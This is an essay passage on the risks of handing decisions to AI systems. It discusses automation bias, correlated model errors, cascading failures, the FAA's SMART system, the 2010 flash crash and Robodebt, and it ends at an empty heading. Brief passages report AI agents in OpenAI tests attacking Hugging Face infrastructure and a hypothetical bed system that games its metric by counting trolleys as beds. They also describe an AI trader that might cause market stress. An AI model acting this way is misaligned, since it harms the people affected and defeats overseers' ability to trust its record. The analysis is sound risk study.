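A reviewer who approves nearly everything costs money and causes delay, and sometimes the evidence seems to favour removing the reviewer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors up to six written cases, with or without access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76 per cent for doctors with the model and 74 per cent for doctors without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also reports that the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

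The trial gives better evidence that the model could diagnose a well-described case than that it could replace a doctor. Somebody had already examined the patients in these cases and written down what mattered, which is a large part of a doctor's job. A hospital could still conclude from the trial that its doctors were hindering the model.

The need for fast decisions also gives AI systems more control. Sotala cites a 2012 Human Rights Watch report on defences that shoot down incoming missiles and rockets. Their operators have a few seconds to accept or override the computer's plan, which is hardly enough time for a meaningful decision, so removing the operators would change little. Sotala also mentions robots that locate snipers and point them out to soldiers. If the soldiers have learned to trust the robot and fire where it points, arming it would only remove a formality.

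Once the bed system acts alone, staff can catch its errors only after they have happened. They may still be able to move a patient it sent to the wrong ward, but if it discharged a patient who then collapsed at home, it may be too late to help her.

After a few years, the authority may be unable to manage without the system. The authority has stopped training bed managers, the experienced ones have left, and the hospitals have arranged their work around allocations that arrive every few seconds. Shaw and Nave cite endoscopy research in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to an algorithm became worse at diagnosing without it. Staff can still switch the bed system off, but that may now endanger more patients than leaving it on.

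### Settling a group's decision without a vote

Even a system that nobody has put in charge can settle what a group of people decides.

One way an AI system can gain influence over a decision is by advising many of the people who make it. If 20 members of a 101-member legislature always follow the system's recommendation on a yes-or-no vote, and the other 81 each vote as if by tossing a coin, the recommended side wins about 99 per cent of the time. With ten followers, it wins about 85 per cent of the time.

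An AI system's recommendation may get a bill passed even when most members lean against it. Suppose that each of 101 members, without a recommendation, has only a 40 per cent chance of supporting a bill. The bill would then pass about 2 times in 100. If 20 members follow a recommendation to support it, it passes about two times in three, even though the other 81 members' chances are unchanged. Real members vote in parties and influence one another, so these figures won't match any actual parliament. This calculation also assumes that only the recommendation leads the 20 members to vote the same way, and if they all rely on one system, they also share its errors.

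Another way is to choose which options people consider. Suppose a health board has three members and three plans for spending its budget: a city hospital (A), rural clinics (B) or home nursing (C). One member ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and another C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in the eighteenth century. If the board votes on two plans and then puts the winner against the remaining plan, the order of the votes decides the result:

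- A against B, then the winner against C: the board chooses C.
- B against C, then the winner against A: the board chooses A.
- C against A, then the winner against B: the board chooses B.

An AI system that only draws up the agenda can therefore determine which plan the board adopts, even though every member votes freely. A shortlist can have a similar effect even when the members' disagreement doesn't form a cycle. If a system reduces 200 possible plans to three, the board can reject all three, but it cannot easily choose the best of the 197 it never saw. Automation bias makes such omissions harder to notice, because people tend to overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes.

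A system may also carry out what people have already decided. A legislature might give frail patients priority for hospital beds and let software determine who is frail. The law doesn't specify whether a 78-year-old woman who lives alone and fell once last winter counts as frail, so the software's decision becomes the rule for her and everyone like her. A court could overturn that decision, but only if somebody brought a case.

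### How far delegation has gone

American air-traffic planning has moved quickly towards using AI, while leaving people with the final say. On 21 September 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started using a system called SMART, short for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories, around Washington's airports. On 10 November it announced an extension to all 22 of the country's air route traffic control centres, which manage high-altitude traffic. The system combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and staffing, and predicts where congestion will develop. It uses predictive AI, not the generative kind behind chatbots, as Davis explains in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*

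AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* describes how specialists in Washington study the AI system's output and send proposals to the FAA's command centre in Virginia. The command centre passes them to local facilities, where managers decide whether to adopt them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. People in three places can therefore stop a bad recommendation, although each may assume someone earlier in the chain has checked it.

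SMART's errors should also do little harm for now. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* says the system is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety, so a bad recommendation would mostly waste time and fuel. When a communications failure stopped departures across the country for more than four hours on 13 November, reporters asked whether SMART was responsible. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said it was not connected to STARS or ERAM, the systems controllers use to track aircraft. Officials blamed overloaded switches and routers in an ageing telecommunications network. Boston 25 News reports that the fault in this simple equipment disrupted travel for more than a million people. A bad suggestion from SMART could not easily cause that much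 disruption while managers are free to refuse it.

Outside civil aviation, some systems already act without approval for each decision. Banks' software blocks a credit card when its owner's spending looks unusual. Trading firms let programs buy and sell on their own, and one firm, Knight Capital, lost $440 million in 2012 when its software malfunctioned. Sotala and Yampolskiy also mention the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices to which rapid automated trading contributed. Financial firms gave up approving each decision even though all of these programs are narrow and nothing like AGI.

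Armed forces have also wanted to give machines more autonomy. Sotala cites a 2012 study by Wallach and Allen, who found that the US military hoped to move the operators of robotic weapons from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Previously, a robot had needed an explicit order before it could use lethal force. Under the change, an operator would supervise the robot and could intervene.

AI companies have gone further with their own agents. In OpenAI's July 2026 tests, staff could stop a run, but nobody approved each command the agents gave before they attacked Hugging Face.

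### Does a system have to earn its authority?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organisations don't trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in minor tasks. They give the example of a robot told to fetch paper clips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paper clips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone considered letting it run a factory. On this view, a system that took its instructions as literally as the machine in Wiener's bottle factory would never be allowed to run a national economy.

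This is a good argument about errors that are frequent and easy to see, and it fits some of the evidence. The Kentucky judges went back to their own judgement, and the FAA tried SMART in one region before extending it and left the final decision with people. On 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend the system until the agency had answered questions about safety evaluations, training and oversight. House Democrats asked for an audit four days later.

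But the FAA extended SMART nationally only 50 days after the launch, where Duffy had said, "We slow roll this." The lawmakers had asked about a planned 90-day evaluation period and the standards SMART would have to meet before it went national. AVweb found nothing in the announcement that answered their questions about testing and training, although Davis reports that officials said testing, training and assessments had taken place. Since SMART only makes recommendations, the haste may do little harm.

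Competition can shorten a trial much more. Sotala expects established companies to hesitate before putting an AI in control, because a malfunction could cost them a great deal. Start-ups have less to lose and may take the risk to overtake them, and the established companies then have to follow or lose business. Losses like Knight Capital's should make firms more careful, but a firm considers only the losses it bears itself. Suppose a company saves $1 million a year by removing its human reviewers, but this creates a 1 in 100 chance each year of an accident that would cost the company $50 million and everyone else $1 billion. On average, the company gains $500,000 a year and everyone else loses $10 million. A company that kept its reviewers would have higher costs than rivals that removed theirs in almost every year. Regulators could change this calculation by making the company pay for the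 harm to others, if it could afford to.

A system's behaviour in minor tasks may also be a poor guide to its behaviour in major ones. In OpenAI's tests, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure depended heavily on the instructions and software around it, so a good record in one setting may not carry over to another. A system that has learned the wrong goal can behave as intended until conditions change, as the bed system did for three ordinary winters.

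Specification gaming makes this worse because it can improve a system's record. The robot that steals paper clips gets caught because theft is easy to see and everyone knows it is wrong. But a bed system that counts trolleys in corridors as beds will report shorter waits, and unless someone checks the corridors, the authority will see a success and may extend the system to more hospitals.

Rare errors are harder still to find in a trial. The FAA reported that SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights by 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. Even if none of those changes caused a problem, the true rate of problems could be as high as about 1 in 60, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, there could be more than one problem a day if each of the 22 centres rerouted flights as often as the Washington trial did. This may be acceptable for a system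 that advises on delays. An AGI that managed a country's electricity or food supply would need a far lower rate of serious errors, and no trial in a minor task could be long enough to establish it.

A trial with human reviewers also understates the harm a system will cause if the organisation later removes the reviewers. Suppose the bed system makes a dangerous error in 1 of every 1,000 allocations, and reviewers catch nine out of ten of these errors. The authority's records will show harm in 1 of every 10,000 allocations. If the authority lets the system act alone because of that record, the rate of harm will rise tenfold although the system has not changed. Harm can also rise while the reviewers are still in place, if a long run of good results persuades them to stop looking closely.

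## How one error becomes many and spreads

A fault in one region's bed system can do harm elsewhere if other regions have bought the same system or if other systems act on its output. For example, a supplier's software may send drugs to the wrong wards because the bed system has put the patients there.

Copied faults and spreading faults need different precautions. Cutting the links between hospitals would stop a fault from spreading, but it wouldn't fix a fault they all already have.

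### A committee with one adviser

Suppose nine doctors vote on whether patients with a new infection need intensive care. Each is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, so one doctor's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The committee goes wrong only when at least five doctors are wrong together. The chance of that is the sum, for k from 5 to 9, of

C(9, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁹⁻ᵏ

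where C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k doctors out of nine. It comes to about 0.09 per cent, or one vote in 1,100.

If the doctors now have an AI adviser that is right 99 per cent of the time, each has a good reason to follow it, because a doctor who does makes a tenth as many mistakes as before. The effect on the vote depends on how many doctors follow it.

| Doctors who follow the adviser | Votes that go wrong |
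|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 per cent |
| 1 | 0.05 per cent |
| 2 | 0.04 per cent |
| 3 | 0.12 per cent |
| 4 | 0.41 per cent |
| 5 or more | 1 per cent |

If one or two doctors follow the adviser, the committee makes fewer mistakes, because the others can still outvote a bad recommendation. Once five follow it, the adviser decides every vote, and the committee goes wrong 11 times as often as it did without advice. The adviser would have to be right 99.91 per cent of the time to match the unadvised committee.

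If the nine doctors run separate hospitals and never vote, the adviser looks much better. It cuts the average number of hospitals that get each question wrong from 0.9 to 0.09, but it raises the chance that all nine are wrong at once from one in a billion to one in 100. A shared adviser can therefore reduce total errors and still make a nationwide failure far more likely.

These calculations overstate the human committee's reliability, because people's errors also correlate. If all nine doctors learned from a textbook that is wrong in 1 case in 100, their committee will be wrong at least that often, and the adviser may do no harm. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programmers from two universities each wrote a version of the same program without communicating. Twenty-four of the versions had faults, and they failed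 on the same inputs significantly more often than independent versions would have. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes such overlaps partly to shared interpretations of an ambiguous specification.

The same could happen to AI systems that share only their instructions. If a health ministry tells every region to shorten the average wait for a bed, systems from nine different companies might all start counting trolleys as beds.

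### Different companies, similar mistakes

The committee could try to keep its independence by giving each doctor a different company's AI model. How much this helps depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

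Models might give the same wrong answer partly because it would tempt almost anyone who didn't know the right one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) accounted for this by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong option was. The study tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and scored each pair from 0, for no more agreement than expected by chance, to 1, for the most possible. It also measured how differently the models wrote by checking how well a compression program could shrink their texts together. Pairs that wrote most alike averaged 0.167, and pairs that wrote least alike averaged 0.086. Choosing dissimilar models might therefore remove about half of the excess agreement, although the study shows only a correlation.

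Better models seem to share more of their errors. Kim and colleagues found this even among models with different developers and designs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern when AI models judge which of two answers is better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a weaker, openly available one was only 0.07. The pattern was less clear on a second test, about safety. Adding weaker models to a panel makes its errors more independent, but weaker models also make more errors, so the panel's majority isn't necessarily right more often.

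A formula for the variance of a vote shows how much correlation costs. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives it for N voters who are all equally accurate. If the average correlation between them is ρ, their average vote varies as much as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent voters. At a correlation of 0.42, nine voters are worth about two. Adding more hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, or 2.4 in this case. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) arrives at a similar figure for an actual panel of nine AI judges, which was worth about 2.2 independent votes. The panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points lower than independence would predict, and it did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

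*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate (84.3 per cent) than the best single model (90.5 per cent). At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting gave no way to tell which model was right. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

How much models' errors overlap depends on the subject. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models from different families was never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems, but it was marked unanimously wrong on six of 198 difficult science questions. Two of those were marking errors. In the other four, the models shared an assumption. In one, every model gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram.

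*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of three older models on 568 questions about world events. Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. But his measure counts bad luck as error. If two forecasters each give an event a 70 per cent chance and it doesn't happen, they have the same error even if 70 per cent was a reasonable estimate. The 0.77 correlation therefore overstates how much the models' flaws overlap. Spiro also looked for signs that people had started to copy these errors after ChatGPT appeared, and found none on a forecasting site with expert users, though his test would probably have missed a small effect.

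### When everyone adopts the better algorithm

Sharing an algorithm can do harm even when the algorithm has no fault and nothing unexpected happens. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove this for two firms that are each hiring one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own staff or a more accurate algorithm available to both firms. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

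If both firms use the algorithm, the second to hire has to take the next name on the same list. If the algorithm has ranked an excellent candidate too low, both firms will miss her, whereas a firm that relied on its own staff would have had a separate chance of noticing her. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee filling two jobs. Under the conditions of their theorem, the committee does better to hire its first choice and rank the remaining candidates afresh the next day than to hire the top two names on one list.

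The theorem has two conditions:

- When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either ranking is better on average than the runner-up in that ranking.
- The firm that hires second does better if the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking.

If both conditions hold, then for any level of staff accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better by using, whatever the other firm does. Yet both firms would hire better people on average if neither used it.

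The loss can be small. In one example with three candidates, it was about 4 per cent. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the average quality of the people hired fell from 0.552 to 0.551 on a scale of 0 to 1. The loss disappears if the algorithm is much more accurate than the staff, and under some assumptions about ranking errors it never occurs. The effect also depends on competition for the same people. Two hospitals that treat different patients lose nothing when a shared system gives both the right diagnosis. The theorem therefore shows only that a more accurate shared algorithm doesn't guarantee better results overall, not that sharing one is usually harmful.

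### The case for sharing one system

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think it is hasty to compare algorithmic monoculture to farming, as its critics often do. In farming, one disease can destroy a whole country's crop if every field contains the same variety. Hedden and Raghavan doubt, for instance, that a shared algorithm makes the same person more likely to be rejected everywhere.

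Kim and colleagues' simulations of hiring give some support to both sides. In one, 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each employer used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview. If the employers had ranked applicants independently and at random, only about 0.3 per cent would have been left out. But some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable. And when the simulation included competition for staff, employers got the best people by using the newest models, which made similar errors but were more accurate. Applicants who found jobs got the ones they liked best when every employer used the same model, because strong candidates received several offers and could choose.

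*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on how much value a hiring market of this kind can lose and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk. This is reassuring about hiring, where a rejected applicant can try again next year, but it is weaker evidence about decisions that nobody can reverse, such as sending a dying patient home.

A shared system also has an advantage over a field of wheat, because its makers can repair every copy at once. Suppose a country has 100 hospitals, any design for a bed system has a 1 in 10 chance of containing a certain dangerous fault, and staff recognise the fault after it has killed ten patients. If every hospital has its own design, about ten will have the fault and about 100 patients will die. If they share one design and report deaths to one another, ten patients will die if the design is faulty and none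 if it isn't, an average of one.

This advantage depends on more cases leading to faster discovery. Suppose instead that the fault takes 30 days to recognise, however many patients it affects, and kills one patient a day in each faulty hospital. Separate designs would then cause about 300 deaths. A shared design would have a 1 in 10 chance of causing 3,000, which is the same average, but all the deaths would happen in a single disaster. No hospital would then have a working system to take the others' patients.

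### Why some systems turn small faults into large accidents

The best-known account of how faults spread is *Normal Accidents* (1984) by the sociologist Charles Perrow. He wrote it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the core melted.

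Perrow argued that blaming the operators overlooked the plant's design, which made such accidents inevitable. The plant was tightly coupled, which left nobody time to step in, and *interactively complex*, meaning that its parts affected one another in ways the designers hadn't planned and the operators couldn't easily see. In such a system, small faults that would be harmless alone will sooner or later combine and cause an accident. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

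Perrow was most worried about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so there is usually time to fix a muddled timetable, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers know what to watch. He doubted that extra safety devices would make systems with both properties safe, because each device adds connections that can fail in new ways. He also saw a conflict over who should be in charge, because complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, but tightly coupled systems need strict central procedures that everyone follows immediately.

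His theory is hard to test, since almost any accident looks complex in hindsight. Researchers at Berkeley also pointed to organisations, such as American air traffic control, that ran complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents.

Using AGI widely would probably push a society towards the dangerous combination. An AGI that handled a hospital's beds, drug orders and software repairs would link tasks that separate departments used to do, and could act on all of them within seconds. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) likewise warn in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that tight coupling can turn minor disturbances into cascades, which they distinguish from a simple accumulation of local failures.

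### The arithmetic of a cascade

A simple formula shows how sensitive a cascade is to the links between systems. Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average. One failure then leads to R more, which lead to R² more, and so on. As long as R is below 1, the average total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

| R | Average total failures |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
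| 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

The same rise in R makes little difference when R is low but can multiply the damage many times when R is close to 1. Once R reaches 1, the formula gives no finite total, and a cascade may continue until someone stops it or nothing is left to fail.

The average can also misrepresent a typical case. At R = 0.9, if further failures occur at random and independently, about 41 per cent of initial failures cause no others. The average of ten comes from many small incidents and a few very large ones. An operator who has seen several faults stop spreading may conclude that the system is safe when it is close to the threshold.

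Integration raises R in two ways, the first of which is by adding links. If a system sends its output to five others, and each has a 10 per cent chance of failing when that output is wrong, R is 0.5. Connecting four more systems raises R to 0.9, and the average total number of failures rises from two to ten. Each new link may be useful on its own, but whoever adds it may not know how many already exist.

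The other way is by removing the people who might stop a fault from spreading from one system to another. Suppose reviewers catch half of the faults before they reach the five connected systems. Without the reviewers, each system's chance of failing rises from 10 to 20 per cent, and R rises from 0.5 to 1.

Shared errors make a cascade worse because they start it in several places at once. If the same fault causes m systems to fail together, the average total number of failures is roughly m / (1 − R). With ten initial failures and R at 0.9, the average is about 100 failures. The formula assumes that the cascades don't overlap and that R stays constant, but R may fall when people notice the failures and disconnect equipment, or rise when the surviving systems take on extra load.

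### One router and 17 control centres

A small fault can spread widely through a tightly coupled network, as it did on 13 November 2026, when one stopped flight departures across the United States. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026) describes the stoppage as the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Officials did not attribute the failure to AI.

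FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports the account of the cause that the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress on 1 December. On 21 October, a technician for the contractor L3Harris tried and failed to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas. He came back on 13 November and had trouble again, not knowing that a fault in the main fibre-optic line was keeping the router from configuring itself properly. He forced the installation through, and the router set off a flood of messages over a backup copper line.

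The network was soon receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. Older equipment became unstable, which disrupted radio communications and radar feeds. The disruption affected 17 of the country's 22 centres for high-altitude traffic and several facilities that guide planes near airports. It began at about 3.30 p.m. Eastern time, and flights resumed at 8.15 p.m. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,500 flights that day, though not all because of the ground stop.

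Several details fit Perrow's theory. The line's fault, the new router and the ageing equipment caused a national problem only in combination. The backup line, meant to make the network more reliable, carried the flood. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said L3Harris had done the same kind of work thousands of times without such trouble, so its record gave little warning.

L3Harris emphasised a different cause, saying that two types of router were incompatible and that a recent upgrade from copper to fibre had made the problem worse, despite years of testing. Both accounts may be right, and the FAA's analysis was still preliminary. *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Duffy acknowledged shortcomings in the oversight of contractors. Better oversight might have stopped this technician, but a single installation could still have disrupted most of the country's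 control centres.

The network may also have had the same weakness in many places. The messages came from a function that about 60 similar routers also had, and the FAA switched it off on those routers as a precaution. If several of them had malfunctioned together, the flood could have started from several points.

The ground stop was very inconvenient, but it kept the failure from becoming a disaster. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds still worked, and controllers could keep planes on the ground until the network recovered. An electricity grid or a hospital has no equally safe way to pause.

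### The other outages that month

In the days around the ground stop, Microsoft's email, several large banks, Apple, Marriott and an internal network at the US National Security Agency (NSA) also had outages. AI may have contributed indirectly to some of them.

Advanced AI models had been finding software security flaws much faster than before, and organisations were hurrying to patch them before attackers could use them. *AI is driving a wave of system patches* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked badly installed patches to the outages at the banks and the NSA. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in fixing flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that security teams didn't always have time to test every update fully.

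If this explanation is correct, the organisations' errors were correlated even though they ran different software. The sudden discovery of many flaws pressured them all to make rushed changes at the same time. The patches may still have been worthwhile, since leaving the flaws open could have been worse.

The evidence for the link is mixed. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* reports that JPMorgan Chase blamed an internal software bug, Microsoft a hidden defect and the NSA routine maintenance. These statements neither confirm nor rule out a hurried patch. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, told the newspaper that so many failures were unlikely to be a coincidence and suggested a shared supplier, update or dependency. Herbert Lin of Stanford thought a common cause was very unlikely but could not exclude it.

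That week's outages may also have been less unusual than the headlines suggested. Rob Karas, an official at the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, said his team had compared them with outages in the previous 52 weeks and that they were up only "a little bit" (MeriTalk, 2026). This is good evidence against a sudden wave of failures across the internet. It is weaker evidence about the danger of cascades, because a count gives an outage of a small company's website the same weight as the ground stop, and in a system close to the threshold a few large events cause most of the damage.

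### A market that fell in minutes

The American "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 was a faster cascade and involved machines that made decisions. In *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the two federal market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced much of the fall to one investment firm's use of a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The firm had set the program to sell at 9 per cent of the market's recent trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly it sold.

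In a calm market, high volume usually means there are plenty of buyers. That afternoon, high-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, so the firm's program sold faster, even though few investors wanted to buy.

The fall spread from futures to shares. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, and most of that drop took only minutes. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their values just before the fall. Some shares sold for a penny. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading gave buyers time to return, and prices recovered most of their losses within the hour. Researchers still disagree about how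 much of the crash the firm's program caused, and prosecutors later charged a trader who had placed deceptive orders that day.

According to the regulators' account, the crash began with a specification failure. The seller presumably cared about the price, but its instructions ignored price and used trading volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb. The proxy worked until other programs' trading made volume unreliable.

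Financial regulators now worry that AI will make such episodes more likely. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together authorities from major economies, listed correlated behaviour in markets and dependence on a few suppliers among the main risks in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models might take similar positions and amplify a shock. It also said that an AI trading system might learn that it earns more when markets are under stress, and act to cause that stress. Neither warning describes a crash that AI has already caused.

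The European Union's AI Act also covers systemic risk outside finance. It presumes that a model has capabilities that create such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Hacker and colleagues object that this threshold may miss smaller systems embedded deep in critical infrastructure while catching large ones that few institutions depend on. The router in El Dorado would have fallen far below any threshold based on computing power.

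## Why an error may not be caught or undone in time

American flights resumed within five hours of the router failure in November 2026. Controllers noticed immediately because they were losing radar feeds, and everyone involved wanted the network repaired. Other errors last for years, either because nobody notices them or because the people who notice cannot get them corrected.

If an error does harm at a steady rate, the total is roughly

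Total harm = (harm per day × days until correction) + harm that nobody can reverse afterwards

Suppose the health authority's bed system sends three patients a day home too early, and the authority corrects the error after 60 days. By then the error has affected 180 patients. The last term covers harm that continues after the correction, such as permanent disabilities. Delay is much more damaging if the harm grows. An error whose harm doubles every week does about 1,000 times the first week's harm over ten weeks, compared with ten times if the harm stays steady.

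Correcting an error involves noticing it, deciding to act and putting it right, and any of these steps can take a long time.

### Four obstacles to correction

An organisation often judges a system by the number it told the system to improve. Goodhart's law predicts that this number can look good while the system fails, as happened when the bed system counted trolleys as beds. The authority then has little reason to pay for a second measure that might expose the problem.

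Some harm also appears late. If a screening system misses a type of cancer that takes three years to cause symptoms, it will have missed three years' worth of cases before anyone notices the first one. Other harm appears at once but falls on people whom officials rarely hear from, such as prisoners or people who don't speak the country's language. A system's influence can also grow after launch. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system which only gives advice gains power as its user stops second-guessing it. Testers will miss this if they only check before launch that no single answer can do much harm.

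People also cannot review decisions as fast as machines make them. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day, one in 100 people appeals, and a tribunal can hear 60 appeals a day. The backlog grows by 40 a day. After a year it contains 14,600 cases, and a new appeal waits about eight months.

Finally, the organisation may no longer be able to work without the system. Suppose switching the bed system off would cost 300 lives while staff relearned the work, and a fault in it kills one patient a day. If engineers promise a repair within 90 days, the authority should leave it on. If they miss the deadline and promise a repair within another 90 days, the same reasoning favours leaving it on again. After ten months, the fault has killed as many people as the shutdown would have.

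### Robodebt

All four obstacles appeared in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes reported on the scheme in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints her overview of how the scheme worked and why it lasted.

Australian law bases welfare payments on what a person earns each fortnight. The scheme's program instead took the income an employer had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and spread it evenly over the fortnights in that period. If the average was too high for the benefit the person had received, and the person had not supplied other details, the program recorded a debt.

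In a hypothetical case, a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other half. She is entitled to every benefit payment. But the program averages her $26,000 of earnings over the year's 26 fortnights, which gives $1,000 a fortnight. If that is too much to qualify for the benefit, the program bills her to repay all 13 payments, a total of $6,500, and may add a 10 per cent penalty.

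The rule works for someone with steady pay who worked throughout the period. The Commission's expert wrote in The Conversation that it was unlikely to be accurate for many people who don't work standard full-time hours, particularly students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

The government had compared tax and welfare records before, but only to decide which cases to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and asked employers for details where necessary. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. The department still launched the full online system in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 notices a week, about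 as many as the files staff had once reviewed in a year. By late January 2017, it had used averages to bill 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. Eureka Street reports that 526,000 people were wrongly asked to pay, which presumably includes many who never did. According to AAP, the scheme was supposed to save $4.7 billion but saved $406 million and cost $971 million.

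The government had plenty of warnings:

- Late 2014: Government lawyers advise that averaging may not comply with the law. The proposal that goes to Cabinet the next year doesn't mention averaging and says no new legislation is needed.
- December 2016 and January 2017: The media report many debts that are demonstrably wrong, as well as a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service writes to the minister to explain the problem with averaging.
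- April 2017: The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concludes that the system calculates debts accurately from the available information. The department has contributed heavily to his report, and ministers go on to cite it against critics.
- August 2018: An outside law firm's draft advice says that averaging is not permissible. Officials never have it finalised and don't act on it.
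- September 2019: The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advises that averages alone cannot prove a debt. Two people have by then challenged their debts in the Federal Court.
- 19 November 2019: The government announces that it will stop relying on averages alone.

The error was noticed about three months after the full launch, but the decision to act on it came almost three years later. If Eureka Street's count is comparable with the department's, about four in five of the people wrongly billed were billed after January 2017.

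The Robodebt scheme was meant to save money, and a false debt counted towards the savings until somebody disproved it. The government had also included the expected savings in its budget, so stopping the scheme would have left a gap. Many of the people it harmed were poor or ill, and the department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia’s Robodebt scheme* reports that when criticism grew, journalists received victims' personal information in a campaign to deter others from speaking out. Members of a review tribunal did cancel some debts because averaged income could not prove them. The department fixed those cases but kept using the method, and the tribunal didn't publish its decisions, so other people couldn't learn from them.

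The Ombudsman's mistake may have done more harm than having no investigation, because it gave ministers an answer to every critic. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the Australian financial regulator APRA, quotes Holmes's finding that none of four oversight bodies had presented "any hindrance to the Scheme's continuance". She also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of legal basis, so some of the delay was deliberate and Robodebt was not purely an accident.

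### What would carry over to AGI

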